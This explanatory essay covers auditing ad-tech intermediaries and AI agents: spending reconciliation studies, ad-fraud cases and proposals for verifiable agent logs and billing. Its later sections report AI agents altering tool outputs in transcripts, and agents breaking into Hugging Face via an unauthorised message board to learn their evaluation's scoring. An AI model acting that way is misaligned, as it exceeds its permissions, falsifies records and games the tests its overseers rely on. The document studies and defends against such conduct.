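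ISBA and PwC repeated the exercise and published the results in January 2023. Publishers' share had risen to 65%, and the unexplained part had fallen to 3%. Some hidden fees may have disappeared, but better records would also shrink the unexplained part, and the totals don't show how much each contributed.

A small gap doesn't prove good behaviour either. Suppose a bot loads the recipe page and the ad. The bank pays £5.00, each platform keeps its agreed fee, and the rest reaches the publisher. Every record matches, even though no person saw the ad. ISBA's study states that it did not address money lost to fraud.

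### The American studies

The Association of National Advertisers (ANA), ISBA's US counterpart, had less trouble with matching records and more with getting access to them. Sixty-seven companies wanted to take part in ANA's *Programmatic Media Supply Chain Transparency Study* (2023), but legal and other obstacles kept 46 of them from getting the records of their own advertising. The remaining 21 had spent $123 million on 35.5 billion impressions. Three large buying platforms, run by The Trade Desk, Amazon and Yahoo, chose not to participate.

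Where platforms and verification firms supplied impression-level logs, more than 99% of the records matched. That is much higher than 12%, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the American figure leaves out companies that supplied nothing. Twelve of the 19 suppliers approached provided logs.

ANA's study was also broader than ISBA's. After subtracting platform costs, ANA removed spending on four kinds of impressions: invalid traffic, ads that weren't viewable, ads the verification firm couldn't measure, and ads on "made for advertising" websites, which exist mainly to carry ads. An ordinary display ad counts as viewable if at least half of it was on screen for one second. ANA has since turned the study into a quarterly benchmark.

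| | 2023 study | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform and other transaction costs | 29% | 25.9% | 27.2% |
| Spent on impressions that failed a quality test | 35% | 30.8% | 27.7% |
| Spent on impressions that passed | 36% | 43.3% | 45.1% |

In ANA's 2023 study, 36 cents of each dollar reached consumers and intermediaries kept 29 cents. Most of the other 35 cents went to sellers of ad space for ads that ANA considered worthless or could not check. ANA's 36% therefore can't be compared with the 51% that publishers received in ISBA's first British study. ANA's breakdown also leaves out agency fees, which ISBA counted.

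Access has improved since then. ANA's *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026) reports that in the first quarter of 2026, 86 advertisers had asked their suppliers for logs and 66 had received them with permission to use them. In the newest figures, published in August, a record 45.1% of spending went to impressions that passed every test (ANA, 2026).

The benchmark's results look more certain than they are, for two reasons. It counts unmeasurable ads as a loss, although some of them surely reached people. In the first quarter, the worse-performing half of advertisers spent 21.4% of their money on such ads. The benchmark also put spending on invalid traffic at 0.1% in the second quarter, but that figure depends on how verification firms classify traffic. When the buying platform's log matches the verification firm's log, both companies have counted the same impression, but the logs would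 also match if the firm had mistaken a bot for a person.

The published breakdown also has no line for unexplained money. In the first quarter's figures for each half of advertisers, the sellers' share exactly equals what remains after the listed costs, so it could include money that disappeared before reaching the publisher. ISBA's first study would have exposed such a loss, because PwC had revenue data from the publishers.

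Advertisers can use matched logs without settling who was dishonest. One large consumer goods company moved its spending to the sellers that gave it the most usable ads for its money, and cut its cost per thousand usable ads by 28% in five months. But in a 2023 ANA survey of its members, only 41% said their company used these logs, and another 30% didn't know.

### Files that declare who may sell an ad

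Reconciling payment records after a sale can show where the money went. The ad industry also publishes records that let buyers check a seller before buying, mainly to stop obscure websites from selling their ad space under the names of better-known ones.

Suppose a selling platform offers the bank a slot on the recipe site, from seller account 4711. The bank's buying platform can first check ads.txt, a public file on the recipe site that lists the accounts allowed to sell its space. It can then check sellers.json, a public file in which the selling platform lists its accounts and the businesses behind them. Finally, it can check the supply-chain record inside the bid request, where each company that handles the slot adds an entry. The offer passes if ads.txt lists account 4711, sellers.json links that account to the recipe site's owner, and the supply-chain record contains no unexpected reseller.

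These checks depend on what the companies declare about themselves. *The Inventory is Dark and Full of Misinformation* (2022) compared publishers' and platforms' files and found several kinds of discrepancy. Some ads.txt files authorised an account that did not exist in the platform's sellers.json. Some platforms marked sellers as confidential and left out their names and domains. The standard permits confidential listings, but they prevent a buyer from following the chain to its end.

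Websites that publish misinformation had more of these errors in their ads.txt files than other websites, even after the researchers adjusted for popularity. The platforms that worked with these websites were also more likely to have sellers.json files that made the check fail. This suggests that some errors benefit the people who make them, though a badly run website might also make more mistakes in both its articles and its ads.txt file.

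Unrelated websites can also share one seller account, a practice researchers call pooling. If the recipe site shares its account with a site the bank has rejected, the bank may pay the rejected site while believing it is buying space on the recipe site. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Vulnerability Notifications in the Ad-Tech Supply Chain* (2024) concludes from earlier measurements that few companies had adopted the standards properly, that false declarations were a serious problem, and that enforcement was too weak for the files to prevent fraud by themselves.

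Even a perfect set of files shows only that a seller had permission to sell, so the recipe site could pass every check while using bots to generate its traffic.

### Four accurate records of one washing machine

An AI agent's user also needs to know who had permission and what they did with it. Suppose a woman sets a spending limit of €600, and her agent orders a washing machine for €580 and accepts the shop's €59 extended warranty. She disputes the €639 charge.

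| Who holds the record | What it shows | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| User | Her request, the order confirmation and the card charge | What the agent did in between |
| Agent provider | Her request, her permission to use the card, and the steps that the provider logged | Proof for outsiders that the log is accurate and complete |
| Shop | An order for a machine and a warranty, from an account with valid access | Her €600 limit |
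| Payment company | A valid card payment of €639 to the shop | Her limit, and usually what she bought |

All four records can be accurate, but none proves that the purchase was within her instructions. The provider's log comes closest because it contains both the limit and the purchase. However, the provider is a party to the dispute, and the shop cannot check the provider's log.

*Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) traces the problem to how websites grant access. Many use a standard called OAuth. The user approves an application once, and the application receives a token, a piece of data it presents whenever it acts for her. If she connected her shop account in March, the token may still let the agent check out in May, whatever she asked it to do that day, and the shop will ship the order because the token is valid.

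Luitel proposes sending the instruction with the purchase. The provider would translate the woman's request into limits that a computer can check, such as a total of €600, and she would approve the translation. The provider would sign these limits digitally, so that the shop and the payment company could tell where they came from and whether anyone had changed them. A random reference number for this one task would appear in every company's records. At the checkout, the shop would compare the order with the signed limit and refuse to charge €639.

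Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) does part of this. According to Luitel, it records the limits the user approved and the information each company received, and the companies can produce these records in a dispute. AP2 does not settle who bears the loss, how long companies must keep the records, or how anyone retrieves them later.

A limit of €600 would stop the warranty but not steering, since the €580 machine and another shop's equally good one for €520 are both within the budget. A bad translation would also defeat the system. If the provider left out the maximum width of 60 centimetres and she didn't notice, every later check would approve a machine that doesn't fit in her kitchen. Luitel therefore wants providers to keep her original words too.

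### What American law might require

Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act (S. 5051) on 21 July 2026. The bill defines a "custodial user agent" as an agent with permission to act for a user in a transparent, documented, limited and revocable way. These agents would generally have to record their actions in real time. The bill would also direct the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to find or develop technical standards for proving that a user delegated authority and for keeping records that an auditor can check.

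Luitel points out that the bill does not expressly require anyone to connect the records of different companies. A provider could therefore comply by keeping a full log of the washing-machine purchase, even if the shop's order included no reference to the task and no limit. The advertising studies suggest that such records would be hard to match. PwC had willing participants at both ends and still failed to match 88% of the impressions, largely because the companies hadn't recorded the same details in the same way.

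NIST's draft concept paper from February 2026 covers agents that work inside an organisation, where one employer controls both the agent and most of the systems it uses. It leaves agents from untrusted outside sources, including a consumer's agent arriving at a shop, for later.

### Who should keep the agent's log

*An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes a common structure for these records. It is a May 2026 draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. Such drafts have no official standing and lapse after six months unless someone renews or replaces them.

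The draft describes four types of record. In the washing-machine case, an interaction record would contain the woman's request and any approvals she gave. A delegation record would cover the authority she gave the agent and any authority it passed to other agents. An action record would show the order as it reached the shop. An authorisation transition record would list each change in what the agent could do, for example if she raised the limit to €650 on Wednesday and withdrew the card on Friday. An auditor can use this last type to work out which permissions applied at the moment of purchase, since they may differ from those that apply when she complains.

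Kuehlewind and Birkholz want each party to record its own part, and the shop to record the request it actually received, regardless of what the agent later reports. They also separate the agent from the service that stores its records, on the grounds that an agent's own log cannot settle a dispute with another party.

Some commercial products combine these roles. Digiday's *Media agencies build audit tools to prevent AI agents from overcharging* describes a test in which the advertising agency Rise lets AI agents buy media for a supermarket chain. Rise checks the agents with a log from PubMatic, which records the time and details of every change they make. PubMatic earns money from its platform for selling ad space, yet it also keeps the record of what the buyer's agents did. Rise's staff can also ask an agent why it made a change. The answer may help them find a mistake, but it is much weaker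 evidence than the time-stamped record of the change.

Users can sometimes keep a log themselves. *AudAgent* (Zheng, Chen and Hu, 2026) describes a tool that runs on the user's device and compares an agent's handling of personal data with its privacy policy. Several language models read the policy and vote on which data the agent may collect, for what purpose, with whom it may share them, and how long it may keep them. The tool then inspects the data that pass between the user, the agent and outside services, and shows a warning when something does not fit the policy. For example, if the policy allows the agent to give an address to a delivery company, the tool would accept that but could flag the agent for sending the same address to an advertising service.

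Zheng and colleagues found that many privacy policies lacked explicit safeguards for highly sensitive data such as US social security numbers. Agents built on Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek often did not refuse to process such numbers with outside tools. Checking the agents only against the policies would not have flagged these transfers, so AudAgent also has its own rule that blocks them.

AudAgent works only if the software that directs the agent runs on the user's device, because it can't inspect an agent that runs entirely on its provider's servers. It also can't follow data after they leave the device. A policy may promise deletion after 30 days, but the user's device has no record of whether the data were deleted.

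### A deposit that pays out when the log shows a violation

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) adds financial backing to the log. A provider makes a promise that a computer can check, such as "no payment above the approved limit", and deposits money to back it. The deposit sits in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that pays out according to fixed rules.

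While the agent works, software logs each tool it uses, along with the inputs and the reported result. After every entry, the software calculates a hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters the data behind it. If T₁ to Tₙ are the first n entries, the hash is

hₙ = H(T₁, …, Tₙ),

and the software signs it and sends it to the user. It also puts hashes on the blockchain from time to time. The log itself stays with the provider.

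A user who believes the agent broke a promise pays a small bond and files a claim. The provider has three days to send the log to an independent verifier, who checks it against the hashes and applies the rule. If the log shows a violation, is missing, or doesn't match the hashes, the contract pays the user and returns her bond, so a provider gains nothing by losing the log. If the log shows no violation, the provider keeps the bond.

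Hua and colleagues tested the rules on 709 runs that contained violations, from three existing collections of agent tasks. With the logs that the agents normally produced, the system detected at least one violation in 63.6% of these runs. Many of the failures occurred because the logs lacked structure. When a customer approves a refund by typing "sure, go ahead", a simple rule can't determine exactly what she approved. The researchers therefore changed the software in two of the collections to record approvals and other relevant facts as separate data fields, and the detection rate rose to 79.8%.

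The average combines very different results from the three collections. In AgentDojo, where an attacker tries to trick the agent, the system caught more than 90% of the violations without any changes. But the researchers knew the attacks and could write rules to match, such as a ban on messages that contain one particular phishing link. In the other two collections, which cover customer service and office work, detection rose from 18% to 59% of 282 runs. These results better indicate what such rules would achieve when nobody knows the violation in advance, and they make a stronger case for structured records.

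With the improved logs, the system raised false alarms in 22 of 298 runs without violations (7.4%). In one case, a user asked the agent to email hotel details to his wife and gave her address in the request. The rule flagged the message because her address wasn't on the structured list of permitted recipients. False alarms cost money because the rule's verdict determines whether the deposit is paid out. The labels for the customer-service and office runs were also imperfect. Three language models voted on which of these runs contained violations, and the result matched human reviewers' judgments in 51 of 60 sampled runs.

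### An unaltered log can still be incomplete

Hashes are very good at revealing changes to a log. If the provider deletes the entry for the €59 warranty after the woman complains, the log will no longer match the hash on her computer. This protection is useful because agents, as well as companies, may tamper with records. Hua and colleagues cite an investigation of the 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The investigators, METR (an independent evaluator) and Redwood Research (a safety group), found that the agents had altered what their tools returned in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed.

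A hash covers only what the software logged. If the agent hands the checkout to a second agent that nobody connected to the logging software, and the second agent accepts the warranty, every hash will still match because the log never contained that step. Hua and colleagues assume that the provider has installed the software correctly everywhere the agent uses a tool, and they leave this kind of gap for future work. Their log also can't show everything a powerful tool did. For example, it might record the agent's command but not which files the command deleted.

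Kuehlewind and Birkholz address part of this with attestation, in which the computer that produces a record supplies evidence of what software it was running. An auditor could then confirm that the approved logging program was switched on. A separate transparency log, where companies can add entries but not remove them, shows that a record existed at a certain time. Neither method guarantees that the agent acted only through the channels the logging program covers.

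The best way to check that a log is complete is to compare it with another company's record of the same event. The shop's order includes the warranty, so if the agent's log does not, the auditor knows the log is incomplete, even if all its hashes match. The advertising studies worked the same way. PwC found the unexplained 15% only by comparing two companies' logs.

This check fails when nobody else recorded the event. If the agent read the €520 offer and rejected it, the shop may have a record of the visit, but not of the reason. If the agent never visited that shop, there is nothing to compare. The check also fails when both companies benefit from the same omission. A shop that pays commission and a provider that receives it could each leave the payment out of the records they show to the user, and the two sets would still match. The strength of a match as evidence therefore depends partly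 on how independent the record keepers are.

### The privacy cost of better records

To reconcile an agent's purchases, companies have to keep detailed records about its users. The washing-machine log contains the woman's address, her budget, the pages the agent read and perhaps other things she mentioned while it worked. If every company attaches the same reference number to a task, anyone who obtains several of their databases can link the records. Luitel therefore wants each reference number to be short-lived and visible only to the companies involved in that task.

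Under his checkout rule, a shop that has to confirm that an order costs no more than €600 may learn that she was willing to pay that much. If the shop knows this before it quotes a price, it has little reason to offer her the machine at €540. The payment company could check the limit instead, or the agent could reveal it only after the shop had committed to a price. Neither arrangement would help on her next visit if the shop remembered the limit.

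Hua and colleagues keep the log off the blockchain because it may contain private data, and publish only the hashes. The verifier still sees the log when a user files a claim. They note that a provider could avoid showing it to the verifier by using a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a calculation is correct without revealing the data. That would work for a rule about a spending limit, but a person would have to read the conversation to settle a dispute about whether "get me something quiet" covered a machine with a noisy spin cycle.

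### Paying for work that nobody else can see

Some charges have no second record. Many AI providers bill by the token, a unit of text that is often a word or part of a word. Before answering, a model may produce long reasoning that the provider bills for but does not show in full.

Suppose output costs $10 per million tokens (again an invented price), and an agent's reply contains 300 tokens. The provider bills for 12,000 tokens, or 12 cents, because the model also produced 11,700 hidden tokens. If the provider overstated the hidden tokens by a fifth, the customer would pay about 2.3 cents more and see the same reply. Over a million tasks, the provider would collect an extra $23,400. In the bank's case, the publisher keeps its own records, which might differ from the buying platform's, but here only the provider counts the tokens it bills for.

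A provider that charges by the token can overcharge even for visible text. A model can produce the word "washing" as one token or as "wash" and "ing", and the customer sees the same word either way. In *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) showed that a provider could profit by reporting more tokens than the model used, without raising suspicion. They proposed charging by the character instead, because a customer can count characters and the provider gains nothing by dividing them differently. This would remove the incentive to misreport text that the customer receives, but the customer still couldn't count hidden reasoning.

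To check the count of hidden reasoning tokens, Sun and colleagues (2025) proposed a system called *CoIn*. The provider commits to a set of hashes built from the hidden tokens, and an outside auditor checks samples of them without seeing the whole text. The auditor also tests whether the samples are relevant to the answer, since a provider could otherwise pad the reasoning with filler, bill for it, and still report an accurate count. In the researchers' experiments, CoIn detected inflated counts up to 94.7% of the time. It needs the provider's cooperation, which a dishonest provider is unlikely to give.

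A provider could also charge for one model and run a cheaper one. Gao, Liang and Guestrin checked for this in *Model Equality Testing* (2024), using Meta's Llama models, which anyone can download and run. They sent the same prompts to commercial services and to their own copies, then tested whether both sets of answers could plausibly have come from the same model. The answers from 11 of 31 services failed this test. Like PwC's 15%, these mismatches are unexplained. A service may have compressed the model to save money, but it may also have used different settings or made a mistake.

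The test requires a trusted copy of the model, which customers don't have for proprietary models. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that tests based only on a model's answers often fail when the substitution is subtle or when the provider sends only some requests to the cheaper model. Tests that use the probabilities the model assigned to each token do better, but many providers don't release those probabilities. The researchers also considered secure hardware that can attest which model it is running, which would give the customer a record that doesn't come from the provider's billing department.

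Businesses can at least control the part of the process they run themselves. Digiday reports that, after some people used 1.5 million tokens in a day, the agency Dept now sends all staff requests through a central gateway that chooses the model for each one. A gateway like this can record which model the agency asked for and how much text came back, and the agency can compare both with its bill. Rise, which tests buying agents with PubMatic's log, has no such figure for its experiments because the log does not include token costs. Its staff make an estimate from licence fees, token spending and hours saved, using what one executive called "a very rough math equation".

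## Frauds found by investigators and by advertisers who stopped spending

Advertisers have often had to pay ad networks for views and clicks that only the networks could see, much as customers are billed for hidden tokens. Some learned of fraud from investigators who had obtained the fraudsters' files. Others stopped buying ads from a network and checked whether they lost any customers.

### Methbot's invented viewers

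Aleksandr Zhukov, a Russian who called himself the "king of fraud", ran an ad network named Media Methane. Other networks paid it to place ads, mostly video, on publishers' websites. Zhukov instead put the ads on nearly blank pages of his own and rented computers in data centres to play them.

Suppose the bank from the savings-account campaign had been buying video ads at the time. One of Zhukov's computers would open a blank page and send a selling platform a request that named the New York Times as the site. The bank's buying platform would bid, win and pay, and the money would reach Media Methane after each company in between had taken its fee. The computers also simulated mouse movements, stopped and started the video, and appeared to be logged in to Facebook. Zhukov had leased hundreds of thousands of IP addresses and registered them under false details, so a platform that looked up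 the visitor's address would find a home internet customer instead of a data centre.

The scheme ran from September 2014 to December 2016. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian Cybercriminal Sentenced to 10 Years in Prison for Digital Advertising Fraud*, it used more than 2,000 servers and impersonated the sites of more than 6,000 publishers.

The verification firm White Ops (now HUMAN) discovered Methbot and named it after the word "meth" in its code. AdExchanger's *White Ops Blows The Lid Off A $1 Billion-Plus Russian Botnet* reports that the firm first noticed the operation in September 2015, when it was still small, and followed it for more than a year. White Ops published its findings and a list of the IP addresses in December 2016.

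This was a success for ad verification, though other detectors missed the same traffic. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2018) alleges that in October 2016 Zhukov found that one American security firm did not flag his traffic as fraudulent, and called the scheme "magnificent". Two months later he offered to supply a possible partner with traffic that would pass several firms' filters.

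### Three million dollars a day, or seven million in all

When it announced the discovery, White Ops (2016) said that Methbot's operators were stealing as much as $3 million to $5 million a day. According to Krebs on Security (2016), a security news site, White Ops estimated how many video ads Methbot could show in a day and multiplied that by an average price of $13 per thousand. The result was a range of $2.6 million to $5.2 million, for which Methbot would have had to show 200 million to 400 million ads a day.

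Zhukov's group kept its own count, which prosecutors later obtained.

| | White Ops's estimate | The group's own record of one day in October 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Ads shown | 200 to 400 million | 16 million |
| Price per thousand | $13, paid by advertisers | About $3.50, received by the group |
| Money in a day | $2.6 to $5.2 million | $56,000 |

The computers had sent 442 million bid requests that day, so fewer than 4% of them led to an ad. Advertisers paid somewhat more than the group received because of fees along the way, but fees can't explain a gap this large. White Ops had mostly measured what Methbot could offer and had assumed that buyers took it at a high price.

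Prosecutors said advertisers paid more than $7 million over the whole scheme. At White Ops's rate, Methbot would have taken that in under three days. The prosecutors' figure could be too low, since it covers only payments that investigators could trace. But prosecutors also found that Zhukov kept 75% of the proceeds and made more than $4.8 million, which implies a total of roughly $6.4 million. Traffic on one day in October may also have been lighter than in the weeks that followed, because White Ops saw the volume climb steeply that month. In December, though, Zhukov, who had a strong incentive to exaggerate, was advertising only 20 to 50 million impressions a day.

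An auditor of AI agents could make the same mistake by multiplying the number of unauthorised payments an agent attempted by the average price, when most of those payments had failed.

A jury convicted Zhukov of wire fraud and money laundering in May 2021, and the judge sentenced him to ten years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $3.8 million. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the conviction in *United States v. Zhukov* (2023), an order that also describes the evidence. A White Ops employee testified that visits from the IP addresses on the company's list looked like those of bots. It took the FBI's search to link the bots to Zhukov. An FBI computer scientist found IP addresses on his drive, and almost all of them matched White Ops's list. A Google manager testified about payments for the ads sent to the listed addresses, and the trial judge put the loss at $7.6 million.

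### 3ve, and the cost of keeping quiet

While White Ops and Google were assessing the damage from Methbot, they noticed another group of bots that seemed minor. It grew quickly in 2017, and they named it 3ve (pronounced "Eve") because it turned out to be three related operations.

The American charges cover one of the three, which ran from December 2015 to October 2018. Its leader, Sergey Ovsyannikov, had previously bought traffic from Zhukov's group and advised it on avoiding detection. His own operation used other people's computers, infected with malicious software. On each computer, a hidden browser opened a fake page, offered the ad space for sale and played the ad without the owner seeing anything. At one point the group had access to more than 1.7 million of these computers. They had genuine home internet addresses, so the group didn't have to forge registrations.

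Ovsyannikov's group also checked whether security companies had already flagged its computers, looking up 9.7 million IP addresses in about four months. According to the indictment, he told others not to send traffic from a flagged computer to any selling platform that relied on the company that flagged it. Such a platform could have received 3ve's traffic from computers not yet listed, even if its blocklist was accurate.

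Prosecutors calculated that the group took in more than $29 million between January 2016 and May 2017. Later announcements give the same $29 million for the whole scheme, which lasted another 17 months, so the full amount may be higher. *The Hunt for 3ve* (Google and White Ops, 2018) gives no daily loss. It estimates that all three operations together sent between 3 and 12 billion bid requests a day at their peak, and warns that many of these may never have led to a charge. This is more careful than White Ops' earlier claim about Methbot.

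Ovsyannikov and a colleague, Yevgeniy Timchenko, pleaded guilty. In 2022 the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Recovers Over $15 Million from Swiss Bank Accounts* announced the return of $15.1 million, about half of the known proceeds, and described a third man, Aleksandr Isaev, as still at large.

White Ops published its report on Methbot almost two years before the arrests. Prosecutors allege that Zhukov's group responded by deleting more than 26,000 emails from one account and 96,000 from another. Google (2018) and White Ops referred the 3ve case to law enforcement and said nothing in public until the charges were ready, so that they could study the whole system before shutting it down while the operators believed nobody had noticed them. Both companies worked to protect their own customers in the meantime, but advertisers that used neither had no warning. Whoever finds an AI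 agent defrauding its users will also have to choose between publishing right away and collecting evidence while the users keep losing money.

### Uber turns off most of its ads

Uber began to doubt its own advertising without access to anyone's private files. It was buying ads to persuade people to install its app. It bought them through Fetch, a mobile ad agency, which bought from many smaller networks. The networks earned money when an ad led to an install, and the credit usually went to whoever had reported the last click.

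As with Honey's last-minute cookie, this arrangement rewards a company for stepping in just before a sale that would have happened anyway. Suppose a man decides to install Uber because his friends use it. An ad network that reported a click from his phone that morning gets the credit, even if he never saw an ad. In what the industry calls click flooding, a network reports enormous numbers of clicks nobody made, and gets credit when some of them match people who were already about to install the app.

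Uber discovered the fraud after trying to stop its ads from appearing on Breitbart, a right-wing news site. The ads kept appearing there after the company had decided to stop advertising on the site, so Kevin Frisch, who ran this part of Uber's marketing, turned off the networks responsible, which accounted for about 10% of spending. Birmingham's *How Uber Learned It Had A Huge Ad Fraud Problem* reports that Frisch eventually turned off $100 million of an annual $150 million and "basically saw no change in our number of rider app installs".

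In a later lawsuit, Uber added that when it suspended these campaigns in March 2017, "organic" installs, for which no ad gets credit, rose by almost exactly as much as paid installs fell. AdExchanger's *Is Uber’s New Ad Fraud Lawsuit Futile Or Game Changing?* calls this a telltale sign of networks taking undeserved credit. The rise in organic installs isn't a second piece of evidence, though, because every install counts as either paid or organic. If the total stays the same and paid installs fall, organic installs have to rise by the same amount.

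The evidence is therefore that total installs stayed flat when Uber cut its ads. WYTLABS's *How Uber’s Advertising Team Combated Ad Fraud Amid Period of Protest* quotes Frisch as saying that riders were leaving at the same time because of #DeleteUber, a boycott campaign. If the boycott was growing during the cuts, the flat total is even stronger evidence against the networks. If it was fading, returning riders could have made up for installs that the ads had really been bringing in. Uber had no comparison group of cities where the ads kept running, or at least published no such comparison. Still, if most of the ads worked, it is hard to explain why cutting $100 million of them had no visible effect.

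### What Uber alleged and what the courts decided

Uber sued the ad agency Fetch over alleged ad fraud in September 2017. It had paid Fetch $82.5 million since 2015 and wanted at least $40 million back, according to Marketing-Interactive's *Uber sues Dentsu's Fetch over alleged ad fraud*. Fetch denied the allegations, accused Uber of not paying its bills and sued for payment. Bayles (2018), in *Uber Accused Of Forum-Shopping In $19M Ad Contract Case*, put the disputed bills at $19 million. Uber dropped its federal suit in December 2017 to pursue related claims in a California state court, according to the Oman Observer's *British ad agency files lawsuit against Uber* (2018). By July 2019 its claims there no longer named Fetch, so the fraud accusation against Fetch ended without a verdict.

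The state case had begun when Phunware, one of the networks, sued Uber for about $3 million in unpaid invoices. Uber replied that most of the installs Phunware took credit for came from click flooding. It also alleged that Phunware disguised where the ads ran. In one example from AdExchanger's *Inside Uber’s Fraud Suit Against Phunware*, Phunware allegedly reported clicks from the game Temple Run 2 when the ad was on a pornography search site that automatically sent visitors to the app store.

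Because this case went further, Uber's lawyers got to read Phunware's internal messages. Reed Smith (2021), the law firm that represented Uber, quotes an employee who wrote that it was "time to spin some more BS to Uber to keep the lights on". The firm also reports that Phunware had destroyed logs of where Uber's ads had run and the files of an employee who investigated the fraud. In August 2020 the judge punished Phunware by striking out both its claim and its defence. Two months later, Phunware's *Settlement Agreement and Mutual General Release* (2020) entitled Uber to $6 million, and everyone involved denied wrongdoing. Uber won because Phunware lost the right to defend itself, and no court weighed the evidence of click flooding at a trial.

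In 2019, Uber sued five more networks, which it had paid a combined $70 million through Fetch. One was Taptica, whose parent company settled for $1.7 million to avoid the cost of the case. Alliance News' *Tremor To Pay USD1.7 Million To Settle Uber Lawsuit* (2020) notes that no court had found wrongdoing. YouAppi, another of the five networks, asked the court to reject Uber's complaint.

The most persuasive details in the 2019 complaint came from records. YouAppi reported 55,430 clicks a day on Uber's ads in a flashlight app with 54,735 daily users, which would mean that the average user clicked on an Uber ad more than once a day. Two other networks, BidMotion and Hydrane, reported buying most of their ads on exchanges such as MoPub, but when Uber asked MoPub, it was unaware of any such purchases. Reconciliation can find mismatches like these. Uber learned that it had a problem worth $100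 million a year by turning the ads off, but it needed the records to accuse anyone in particular.

### eBay's useless ads were honest

An advertiser can also see no change after turning off honest ads. In March 2012, eBay stopped paying Yahoo and Microsoft for ads on searches that included its own name, but kept paying Google for them as a comparison. Someone who searched for "eBay shoes" would still see a free link to eBay. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (2015), by Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, three economists who worked with eBay, reports that clicks on free links replaced 99.5% of the lost ad clicks.

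The economists then tested ads on other searches, such as searches for a type of product, by turning them off in randomly chosen parts of the United States. These ads brought in some new and occasional customers, but most of the money went on clicks by regular customers who would have bought from eBay anyway. For every dollar it spent, eBay lost about 63 cents, with a 95% interval from 3 cents to $1.24. If the economists had only compared spending with sales, they would have calculated a return of more than 1,600%, because eBay spent the most on ads when people were already shopping.

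eBay was paying for customers it already had, but nobody defrauded it. Real people saw the ads and clicked on them, and the search engines charged what eBay had agreed to pay. Uber is a similar case. In the newsletter Experimental, an insider describes how the company saved $35 million a year by cutting its ads on Facebook and Meta's other services, and does not accuse Meta of faking the ads.

### What switching off can and can't measure

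An ad network can report how many people clicked and then bought something. It cannot report how many of them would have bought without the ad, because that never happened. The advertiser can estimate it by withholding the ads from some people or places and counting sales there. If Y₁ is the average result with the intermediary and Y₀ the average result without it, the intermediary's real contribution is

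Y₁ − Y₀.

As long as the advertiser counts the sales itself, the intermediary cannot change either average by inflating its reports.

Randomly choosing where to run ads protects the test from events like #DeleteUber. A boycott, a holiday or a rival's price cut should affect places with and without ads about equally, so its effect cancels out when the two groups are compared. Uber instead compared one period with another, so its result included the effects of anything else that changed between them.

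Small effects are hard to see even in a random test. Suppose the bank opens 1,000 savings accounts in a normal week, and a campaign adds 20. Chance alone typically moves the weekly count by about 32, the square root of 1,000. The bank would need about 20 weeks with the campaign and 20 without it before the gap was twice its standard error, and longer in practice, because real demand varies by more than chance. If the campaign cost $2,000 a week and each account was worth $200, the 20 extra accounts would earn the bank $4,000 a week. The bank could easily cancel this profitable campaign because account openings didn't seem to change when the ads stopped. A short test also misses people who see an ad now and open an account next year.

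A bigger weakness for an auditor is that fraud can leave Y₁ and Y₀ unchanged. If a network brings the bank 50 real customers and bills it for 100, the test will correctly show that the network is useful, and the bank may renew the contract. When the test finds no effect, the cause may be bots, bad ads or customers who would have come anyway. The bank can stop paying in any of these cases, but it has to find out the cause before it can demand its money back.

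### Doing the washing-machine purchase again

Auditors could test some AI agents by temporarily withholding them from some users. An agent that renegotiates phone contracts might report that it saved a user €15 a month when the phone company was about to cut the price anyway. To check, an auditor could make a random half of new users wait two months and compare what the two groups pay.

Withholding the agent works badly as a test in the case of the broken washing machine, because the user will buy a new one with or without an agent. It is more useful to compare her purchase with what a different buyer would have got her. An auditor can have a person, or a system unconnected to the provider, repeat a random sample of real purchases. The second buyer gets the user's original request and looks for the best machine on the same day, since prices change, but stops before paying.

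Suppose the auditor repeats 400 purchases and finds that the agent's machines cost €18 more on average. (All these figures are invented.) If the differences have a standard deviation of €90, the standard error is 90/√400, or €4.50, and the 95% interval runs from about €9 to €27. With only 25 purchases, the interval would run from €17 less to €53 more, so the auditor couldn't tell whether the agent's machines cost more or less on average.

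If each repeat costs €15 of somebody's time, the 400 repeats cost €6,000. No user would pay €15 to find out whether she had lost €18. But at €18 a machine, a provider whose agent buys 100,000 washing machines a year would cost its users €1.8 million.

The auditor should compare prices only where both machines meet every requirement the user stated, and count separately how often each buyer chose a machine that didn't. If she asked for a machine at most 60 centimetres wide, one that is 62 centimetres wide doesn't meet her requirement, even if it costs €40 less. For preferences she didn't state, such as how much noise she can stand, the auditor can show her both machines without saying who chose which and ask which she would rather have.

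The second buyer should not tell the shops about the €600 limit. Then, if the agent revealed the limit and the shops raised their prices as a result, the increase will appear in the difference between the two buyers' prices. The second buyer also needs to be independent of the agent. Another agent that was built on the same model or uses the same shopping search might miss the same €520 machine, and the auditor would conclude that the first agent had done well.

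Like eBay's losses, the €18 may have an innocent cause, because an agent that searches badly also overpays. The auditor could split the sample by whether the shop pays the agent's provider commission. If the agent overpaid by €34 at shops that pay it and by €2 elsewhere, she would have good reason to suspect steering. But the shops that pay commission might be more expensive, so she would still want to compare the same purchases with the commission switched on and off. Repeating purchases would also fail to reveal a provider that took a reviewer's commission.

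### What METR could establish from the agents' records

Repeating a purchase can't show why an agent acted as it did. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. METR, the independent evaluator, examined records of the agents' actions and published its findings that August as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

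The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but METR found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to want to learn how the evaluation was scored, not to steal the answers. Hugging Face could have detected the break-in from its own logs, but those logs would hardly have revealed the agents' conversation on OpenAI's side or what they were hoping to find.

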